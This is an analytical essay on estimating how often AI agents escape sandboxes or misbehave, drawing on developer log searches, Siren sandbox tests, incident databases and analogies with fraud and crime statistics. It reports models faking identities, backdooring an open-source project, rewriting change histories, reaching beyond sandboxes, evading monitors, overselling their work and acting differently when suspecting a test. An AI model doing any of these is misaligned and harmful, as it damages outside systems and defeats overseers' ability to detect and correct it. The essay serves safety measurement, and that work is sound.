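In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 tried to hide its actions from people. It used a false second identity and rewrote a project's history of changes when somebody challenged it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A developer's transcript may still record every step when a model deceives outsiders this way. The developer's logs then matter more, because they may be the only accurate record left.

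A developer's logs would be least useful after the most serious kind of escape, in which a model copies itself to a server elsewhere. The developer's transcript might show the copying, but anything the copy did afterwards would be recorded on someone else's machine, if at all.

### Searches by other organisations

Anthropic's search soon exposed cases at other developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta then announced that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) also traced that incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

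Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes these disclosures as one issue that arose from a single evaluation scenario, so they add much less evidence than three independent discoveries would. The break-ins went back months, but the announcements clustered in late July and early August because that was when people searched the logs.

Irregular reviewed its own logs and estimated that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests with thousands of simulations, and the incidents tended to come hundreds of turns into a run. Most monitoring tools were little help because they also flag the attacks that the model is supposed to make.

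The UK AI Security Institute carried out a smaller review after its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into an evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs when they read the evaluation's logs.

METR also scanned its own evaluations. In an August post about its security, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR promised more detail but did not say how many runs the scan covered, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such hacking.

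Google DeepMind has analysed a million tasks carried out by its internal coding agents. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports that most of the flagged events, including some accidental deletions of data, came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. The analysis covered misbehaviour in general, so it does not give a rate of escapes. Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have published both the number of runs it searched for escapes and the number of incidents it found.

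An independent check of that search is pending. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR had not published a report on the four incidents.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it could not have found an escape that Anthropic had missed. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR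 could still publish its main conclusions. For the four incidents, conclusions alone would not be enough to improve the estimate. That would also require knowing how many transcripts METR searched, how it chose them and how many of the known incidents it found without being told where to look.

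## Controlled tests, where every attempt is recorded

Anthropic's log search did not establish how many runs had a way out, or how many agents tried to get out and failed. In a controlled test, the experimenter builds the way out, so she knows how many runs had one. She also logs every command, so her count includes attempts that would not have drawn attention.

A test like this measures willingness more than skill. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes capability tests, which show what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute considers alignment testing a much harder scientific problem.

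### Re-running the Mythos 5 incident

After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, with a realistic but fake internet and no solution among the permitted targets. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of their runs.

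These rates are thousands of times higher than the one incident in 47,002 runs that Anthropic found in its logs. Much of the gap probably comes from the denominator, since every simulated run gave the model both a reason and a way to go out of bounds. The auditor's prodding must account for some of it too. Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would have produced lower rates.

Anthropic also tested models on ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic tested eight released models in a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

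Rerunning a known case can also show how typical it was. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript from the point where it had called off its attack, the same model backed off only about 5.5% of the time.

### Bait outside a weak sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before releasing them. The agent gets a routine software task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something that would help with the task, such as a file or a password, is just outside the sandbox. Nobody tells the agent that it may leave. The weak sandbox sits inside a stronger one, so an agent that gets out can't reach any real systems.

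杨 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Siren distinguishes between reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable claim to permission, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the four newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but engaged in misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The same data could therefore give an escape rate of about one in four or about one in a hundred, depending on which behavior counts as an escape.

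Siren has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, built from 26 weak sandboxes. Every model faces the same scenarios, so comparisons between models are more reliable here than in the re-runs, where the auditor adapts to each model. Anthropic also ran a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

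The table gives the results for three successive Mythos models. A dash means that there is no published figure.

| Test | What Anthropic counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run of the hacking exercise | Severely harmful action | 82% | 33% | — |
| Programming tasks with no permitted solution | Attempt to cross the boundary | 59% | 0% | — |
| Simplified Hugging Face attack | Carrying out the attack | 0% | 0% | — |
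| Separate escape test | Use of outside material | 39% | — | 3.1% |
| Siren | Misaligned use | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% to 1.6% (range for the four newest models) |

The rate of misbehavior depends on the situation and on the wording of the instructions. For Mythos 5.1 alone, it ranges from 0% to 33%. In Siren, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, every model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside.

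Ying and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Missing Boundary*, one of the evaluations that Bouke audited. Agents lost control in 62% of runs after the instructions limiting them had degraded. When the researchers restored the original limits, the rate fell to zero, even though the agents still had the tools to cross the boundary. An attempt rate from a test may therefore be far too high for a company that writes more careful instructions than the test used, or far too low for one that writes vaguer instructions.

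### A rate per run is not a chance per attempt

All the percentages in the table are shares of runs or scenarios. An agent that escapes in 30% of ten-step runs does not have a 30% chance of escaping at each step. A run can contain one opportunity to misbehave or hundreds, so a test with a different step limit would give a different rate.

In Bouke's model, a run can end at any step because the agent finishes the task, stops safely or escapes. Let *e* be the chance that it escapes at a given step and *h* the chance that the run ends at that step for any of these reasons. If neither changes during the run, then:

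chance of escape within K steps = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^K]

Suppose a laboratory tests two agents with a limit of ten steps and publishes an escape rate of 30% for each. The first agent keeps running until it escapes or reaches the limit, and has a 3.5% chance of escaping at each step. At each step, the second has a 15% chance of escaping and a 35% chance of stopping safely. If the laboratory raises the limit to 100 steps, the first agent will escape in 97% of runs, but the second will still escape in 30%, because its runs are nearly always over by the tenth step.

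Two agents can also have different escape rates in a short test but similar rates in a long one. Bouke describes an agent that is equally likely to escape or finish its task at each step. It escapes in 9.2% of ten-step runs if both chances are 1% per step, and in 44.6% if both are 10%. With no step limit, it would escape in half its runs in either case.

Even *e* is the chance that the agent makes an attempt at a given step multiplied by the chance that the boundary lets the attempt through, so it is not the chance that an attempt succeeds. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whose results Bouke reanalyses, measured both parts. Their agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Nobody could have told from the second figure alone whether the agents were fairly restrained or the boundary was fairly strong.

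Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 of those scored the difference fully. In 79, the results did not separate agents that ran out of steps from agents that failed. The experimenters may well have had this information in their logs, but readers need it in the published results to work out an attempt rate.

The formula also assumes that an agent's chance of escaping stays the same throughout a run, which is doubtful. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. If so, a ten-step test may give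 little idea of what happens after several hundred steps, when many of the real break-ins began.

### When the model suspects a test

An experimenter can record every attempt and still get the wrong rate, because the agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), describes one evaluation in which several models almost always mentioned that they might be in a safety test.

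The rate varies between models and tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for its predecessor. 新智元 also describes tests of a DeepSeek model, which showed awareness of being tested 77% to 95% of the time when the safety conflict was obvious. When the testers presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research, the rate fell but was still 25% to 67%.

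These percentages are hard to interpret because a model may mention that it could be in a test without believing it, or may suspect a test and not say so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so.

If a model suspects it is being tested, the measured attempt rate could be too low or too high. A model that wants to look safe will hold back, which makes the rate too low. The patient system in the argument from waiting would do this, and perfect logging would not help, because there would be no attempt to log. But a model might also make more attempts because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which would make the rate too high.

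Anthropic's re-runs show some signs of the second effect. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it seemed to regard everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only when they said the environment was a simulation. It was one, so it is hard to know how much to blame them.

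Yet the belief may be partly an excuse. Mythos 5 said much the same during the real incident, when it was wrong. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to uploading its package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. For this model, at least, recognizing that the target might be real seems to have made little difference to what it did.

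Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the later models either. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do something severe when they did. This is decent evidence that they behave better in this scenario, but it relies on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which may become less useful as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

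### From an attempt rate to a base rate

To estimate the number of escapes in a year, a forecaster could multiply three quantities:

escapes = opportunities × attempts per opportunity × chance that an attempt succeeds

Tests can measure the middle one, at least for situations like those in the test. The last depends on the sandbox, which the experimenter deliberately weakens in a test like Siren. Tests cannot measure the number of opportunities. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how often the conditions in its re-runs, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use.

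This gap can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a year, and one in 1,000 runs in a leaky sandbox with something useful outside. If agents behave as they did in the separate escape test, Mythos 5 would use outside material about 390 times a year and Mythos 5.2 about 31 times. If only one task in 100,000 does, the figures fall to about 4 and 0.3. Switching between these two guesses changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with about 13 for switching models, and no data supports either guess.

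Experimenters can also test only the situations they think of. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests did not show how badly Mythos 5 would behave in such an exercise. Anthropic has since added one, but expects that other gaps in its tests remain.

A test like Siren also can't show what a successful escape would look like outside. The experimenter knows where the bait is and which actions count as taking it, and the agent's activity stays inside the outer sandbox. In the real incident, Mythos 5 got into the security company's database with credentials that the company's own scanner had leaked. Whether the owner of such a system would notice an intruder determines d_s in the odds formula, but a simulated company has no owner who could notice one.

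## Counts compiled from public reports

Some users of deployed AI agents post about what they see the agents do. Researchers have gathered these posts, along with news stories and companies' own accounts, into several collections of AI incidents. Few of the cases are escapes. In most, an agent ignored an instruction, deleted something or lied about its work while running on a machine where its user had put it. People still cite the totals as evidence that AI systems are slipping out of control more often, but the collections include only cases that someone detected and disclosed. Users generally know which agent they were running, so attribution is easier than it was for Hugging Face.

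### Screenshots on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for incidents on the social network X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or unintended without being both. Their method has four steps:

1. They searched for posts that named an AI product, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950.
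2. A cheap language model threw out the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that looks more like scheming-related behaviour than like an ordinary error, and 895 posts reached it.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and were left with 698 incidents.

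Of the 698 cases, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The case that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. A few cases would count as escapes if the users' accounts are right. In one such account, OpenAI's Codex, running in a read-only sandbox, noted the restriction in its reasoning and then wrote a file to disk anyway.

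The scoring is probably decent but hard to check. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly passed just one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule that out.

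The search misses many more incidents because nobody posts about them. A user has to notice that something is wrong, realise it is worth reporting, have an account on X and be free to share a screenshot. Many professional developers are not free to share one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but say that nobody can tell by how much without developers' internal records.

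Public reports are most likely to miss deception, because users who don't know they were fooled can't report it. In one case, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. In another, Grok spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits. We know about both cases because the models eventually admitted the deception. The researchers found no clear cases of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented its real reasoning, and they suspect that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment.

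The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more complaining about AI does not fully explain the increase in incidents. That increase was also much too large to be chance, but a significance test can't show whether the agents changed or the people reporting on them did. Several new agent products came out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents.

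### The Observatory's summer figures

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. In one of the new cases, an agent imitated its user's writing style to instruct itself to delete a folder of source code.

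The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) was typical of the coverage, but the record was for the 30 days ending on 7 August, when the Observatory logged 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. July alone averaged 9.9 a day, slightly below that peak, and June only 5.3. The near-doubling from June to July was therefore mostly a recovery from a slump, and any explanation of the rise should also account for the earlier fall.

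The published totals also suggest when the rise happened. The total for the 30 days to 7 August, which leaves out the first eight days of July and adds the first seven of August, is 32 higher than July's. If early July ran at June's rate, those eight days produced about 42 incidents and the first week of August about 74. In that case, most of the increase came after the first week of July. That was also when Hugging Face and OpenAI made their announcements, and a developer who has just read about agents breaking into a company is more likely to check what his own agent did and post about it.

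Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory rates a growing share of its cases as more severe. This is some evidence against publicity as the only explanation, because publicity alone would tend to bring in trivial cases, such as the OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for an Australian gym class to get its user a place. But the scoring scheme that Shaffer Shane and colleagues published also gives higher scores to cases with better evidence, so scores could rise because people have learned to post the whole transcript, even if the agents haven't changed.

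### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. METR began it for a report on risks from the agents that AI companies use internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report. The cases came from three sources:

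- METR's own tests of what models can do supplied 18. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, account for 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post for the other three.
- Companies taking part in the assessment shared two anonymously.

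Almost half of the incidents therefore come from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic deserves credit for describing its failures in detail, and its large share is almost no evidence that its models misbehave more than others. METR also left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which excludes most of the experiments in which researchers have seen the worst cases.

METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception measures what it did to avoid being found out. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest is for an agent that stays within its task, and the highest is for one that could resist people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model ranks the incidents within each tier. By METR's count, 25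 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Users are unlikely to post about cases like those five, so the Observatory would probably miss them.

No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it. That is a good argument for turning the monitoring on, but it doesn't show that monitoring would catch every incident, because METR could not have listed one in which the agent had successfully erased the evidence.

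METR's zero is strong evidence against widespread clumsy tampering but practically none against skilled tampering, which people are less likely to discover. Suppose that the agent wipes its traces in half of all such incidents. If people discover those incidents a tenth as often as the others, about one in eleven known cases should involve wiped traces. The chance of finding none among 44 would then be 1.5%, so METR's zero would be good evidence against the supposition. If people discover them a hundredth as often, the chance of finding none is 65%, and if people never discover them, it is 100%. These figures treat the 44 as a random draw from the known cases, which they are not.

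METR relied mostly on public reporting for its list, so it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The false transcript entries that OpenAI's agents made in July come close to behaviour that METR had not seen in any of its cases. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. This would help with incidents that companies catch but do not report, though not with those they miss.

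### Databases built from the news

The best-known general collection, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide which to include. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that databases of this kind lack support from industry, and that most of this one's top contributors come from civil society. Its entries draw heavily on news reports, so events that make a good story, such as a deepfake of a politician, are more likely to appear than events that usually don't, such as an agent quietly giving itself permission to edit a repository.

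The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, puts 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and misuse, and 27 in a group for scams and impersonation. Several of the 11 involve people misusing AI, such as a phishing operation that allegedly built its websites with Gemini. In another, an OpenClaw agent tried to delete a Meta employee's emails while she told it to stop. That happened in February, at least two months before it entered the database. The Observatory, which works from posts rather than articles, recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the database contained only a small fraction of their cases.

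Atherton acknowledges that the new batch has a cluster from Kosovo because he became curious about the country's election and worked backwards through its local press. Several noteworthy developments involving agents in late July missed the cut-off and will appear in the next roundup, so anyone who counts cases by roundup will date them too late.

Other projects are subject to the same filters. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, which makes them easier to analyse but can't add incidents that the database lacks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news articles. When the press covered the Observatory's July figure of more than 300 cases, the monitor filed the story as one incident. The resulting entry, OECD's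 *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, has a machine-written explanation that lists injury to people among the harms, although the Observatory had stressed that most of its cases did no significant harm.

### Starting from the sessions

None of these collections can give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from. One group of researchers avoided this problem by starting with 8,600 real transcripts of people working with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from their own staff. They had a language model check every transcript for two kinds of misbehaviour. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening a check or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code that nobody had approved. "Overselling" meant describing the work to the user more favourably than the transcript supported.

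A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model then argued the agent's side of each severe case and could overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed disagreements while refining their rules. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

This count could include cases that the user never noticed or reported, so the rate is far more informative than any number of screenshots. At 1.9%, about 16,000 sessions would produce 306 cases of severe monitor evasion, which is as many incidents of all kinds as the Observatory found in all of July. Developers certainly ran many more sessions than that during the month. The two projects count different things, so I would not calculate a detection rate from them, but the comparison suggests that the Observatory finds a very small share of the incidents that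 occur.

The 1.9% rate measures how often agents dodged a check on their work, not how often they escaped. The people who contributed to a public dataset may not work like other developers. The researchers ran each model on a different, non-random set of sessions, so readers can't use the results to rank the models. An agent that writes down its bad intentions is also easier to classify as flagrant than one that does the same thing silently.

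### How a count can rise fivefold

The number of cases in a public collection is the product of four quantities:

posted cases = use × attempts per use × share noticed × share reported

An attempt here is any forbidden action an agent tries. The numbers in the table are invented to show how modest changes in all four can multiply into a large one.

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
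| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | × 1.6 |
| Attempts per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Share of attempts that users notice | 20% | 25% | × 1.25 |
| Share of noticed attempts that users post | 20% | 25% | × 1.25 |
| Posted cases | 40 | 200 | × 5 |

The count rises fivefold, from 40 to 200, although the agents are only twice as likely to misbehave in a given session. It would have risen just as much with no change in the agents' behavior if use had grown 2.5-fold and users had posted twice as large a share of what they noticed.

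Dividing the 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found by the 1.7-fold rise in screened posts leaves a factor of 2.9. This factor measures the change in the agents only if the number of screened posts grew in step with use, noticing and reporting combined. A developer who switches from a chatbot to an agent that runs all day may post about AI no more often than before, yet the agent has many more chances to delete something. The division can also remove too much, because worse behaviour by agents would itself produce more screened posts. The first problem is worse for the 1.3-fold series, because it covers complaints about AI of every kind.

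According to the OECD's monitor, news coverage of AI incidents has increased but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could easily fall even as agents became more dangerous, if coverage of other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices, grew faster.

Other series would separate the causes better:

- **Use:** the number of agent sessions each month, or better, the number of actions agents took. Developers have these figures.
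- **Attempts per use:** a random sample of sessions each month, scored by the same model under the same rules. The coding-session study could become such a series if its authors repeated it on comparable samples.
- **Noticing:** the share of the bad sessions in that sample in which the user objected to what the agent had done.
- **Reporting:** the number of screenshots that people post of ordinary agent blunders, divided by the number of such blunders that the sampled sessions would lead us to expect.

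The Observatory could check its July figures more easily by comparing the date of each incident with the date of the post reporting it. If publicity drove the rise, many of the late July posts should describe incidents from weeks earlier.

A count can also stay flat while attempts rise. If agents in the example made twice as many attempts per session but hid them well enough to halve the share that users noticed, and nothing else changed, the number of posted cases would stay at 40.

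## Fields that have measured their undetected cases

Financial regulators and police also hear about only some frauds and crimes. Researchers in both fields have estimated how many go unrecorded, and parts of their methods would work for AI escapes.

### Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of the large listed companies in the United States, including the energy company Enron. Enron's accounting scandal destroyed both firms, and Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors while under general suspicion. The new auditors did not want to inherit hidden fraud. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were looking for similar scandals.

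Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud people catch in normal times. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The culprits could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

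One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that it has already published. Leaving out clerical errors, their results imply this calculation:

1. About 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients made restatements, or 14.4%.
2. About 117 of the 2,404 other companies did, or 4.9%.
3. Assume that both groups had misreported equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every case among the Andersen clients. The true rate was then 14.4% in both groups.
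4. Normal scrutiny therefore caught 4.9 out of every 14.4 cases, or about 34%.

The share depends on the kind of misconduct. It was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that led to enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They based it on restatements and auditor-exposed frauds, which the new auditors were most likely to find.

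In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later caught. These were all alleged frauds, which the companies settled out of court. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that get caught, gives about 10% of large companies committing one, caught or not.

The extra scrutiny can't have exposed all the misconduct. If it exposed 80%, the share that people normally catch falls from 33% to 27%, and the share of companies committing fraud rises from 10% to almost 13%. The 10% is therefore a minimum, provided that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they committed fraud one and a half times as often, people normally catch half of all frauds, and the 10% is too high.

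Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000. Andersen's clients looked no worse on eight measures, including scores that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts. The researchers then repeated the main comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found no significant difference. This result also suggests that the new auditors had not simply found frauds early that would have come out anyway, because then the former Andersen clients should have had unusually few discoveries later.

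However, the estimate has changed over the years. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft of the study, estimated that a quarter of corporate fraud was caught and that one in seven companies committed it. The final paper also cites work by Zakolyukina, who modelled chief executives' decisions and estimated a 6% chance of detection, though for accounting manipulation rather than securities fraud.

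Anthropic's July search was a sudden rise in scrutiny of the same kind. It shares the feature that makes the Andersen case so useful, because the runs were over before anyone planned the search and the agents could not have adapted to it. But the search had no comparison group. Anthropic did not leave a similar set of runs under ordinary monitoring to see how many escapes came to light there, and other developers' runs are a poor substitute because they involved different models and sandboxes.

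Irregular's customers are a little like Andersen's clients, because in both cases several companies came under suspicion through one supplier. But a misconfiguration left an escape route open in Irregular's tests, so models there had more opportunities to escape than models elsewhere. A higher count of escapes among Irregular's customers could reflect those opportunities, so it is weak evidence about detection.

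A developer could make a proper comparison by randomly selecting runs for intensive review. Suppose reviewers find 10 escapes in 20,000 of those runs, while ordinary monitoring finds 9 in the other 180,000. The rates are one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, so ordinary monitoring catches about a tenth of what the reviewers can find. Random selection makes the two groups alike, whereas Dyck and colleagues could only argue that theirs were. The reviewers would miss some escapes too, so a tenth would be an upper bound on the share of all escapes that ordinary monitoring catches.

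The fraud study also shows how much detection depends on somebody having a reason to look. People caught 29% of securities fraud at companies with assets below $750 million, against 47% at larger ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to lawyers having less reason to sue a company without much money. An AI escape that harms nobody gives outsiders even less reason to investigate.

### Crimes that victims remember

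The US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews a random sample of households about crimes they have suffered and asks whether anyone told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes that year. They learned of 75% of vehicle thefts but only 25% of other household thefts. Victims may keep quiet because they fear reprisal, think the police would not help or consider the crime too trivial.

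*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the survey with police data. It gives some rates per household and others per resident, so the table converts them into rough counts, assuming 340 million residents. Serious violence means rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and the police figure also includes homicide.

| Crimes in 2024 | Survey estimate | Reported to police, according to the survey | In police data |
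|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Property crime | 13.1 million | 4.0 million | 6.1 million |

About 40% of serious violence was never reported to the police. The figures are too imprecise to show how many reports the police then failed to record, because the survey's estimate of reported violence ranges from about 1.2 to 1.9 million.

The police count more property crimes than households report to them, mainly because the police also count crimes against businesses. But the published rates are 29.8 reported crimes per 1,000 households and 17.9 recorded crimes per 1,000 residents, so a reader who overlooks the different denominators could conclude that the police lose 40% of the reports they receive. Comparing escapes per test run with escapes per customer session could lead to the same mistake.

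The survey misses crimes as well. In 2024 the Bureau gave half of its sample the old questionnaire and the other half a redesigned one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 28.7 violent crimes per 1,000 people with the new questionnaire and 23.3 with the old one. For property crimes, the rates were 138.0 and 97.6 per 1,000 households. The new property total includes 10.4 for vandalism, which the old total left out. Without vandalism, the new rate is about 31% higher than the old one.

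The new questionnaire raised the estimate for rape and sexual assault by 62% but barely changed the estimate for robbery. Asher (2026) points out in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the differences were generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. The Bureau had split the sample at random, so the questions probably explain much of the increase. A second source can therefore show that the first missed cases, even if the second misses some too.

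Two sources can still confirm a trend when they disagree about its size. In the new survey, property crime fell by 19% between 2024 and 2025, to 14.9 million crimes, and serious violence fell by 25%. Police data in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) show smaller falls of 12.4% for property crime and 9.3% for violent crime. The Loss of Control Observatory's summer rise would be more convincing if a source that did not depend on users' posts had also shown one.

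A crime survey works because most victims know that something happened to them. Someone whose car was stolen will remember it when the interviewer calls, whether or not she told the police. The survey leaves out homicide because nobody can interview the victims.

Many AI escapes don't meet this condition. At least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account would have reported no intrusion if an interviewer had called them before Anthropic did. An agent that reads the answer to its test question on a public website has no victim.

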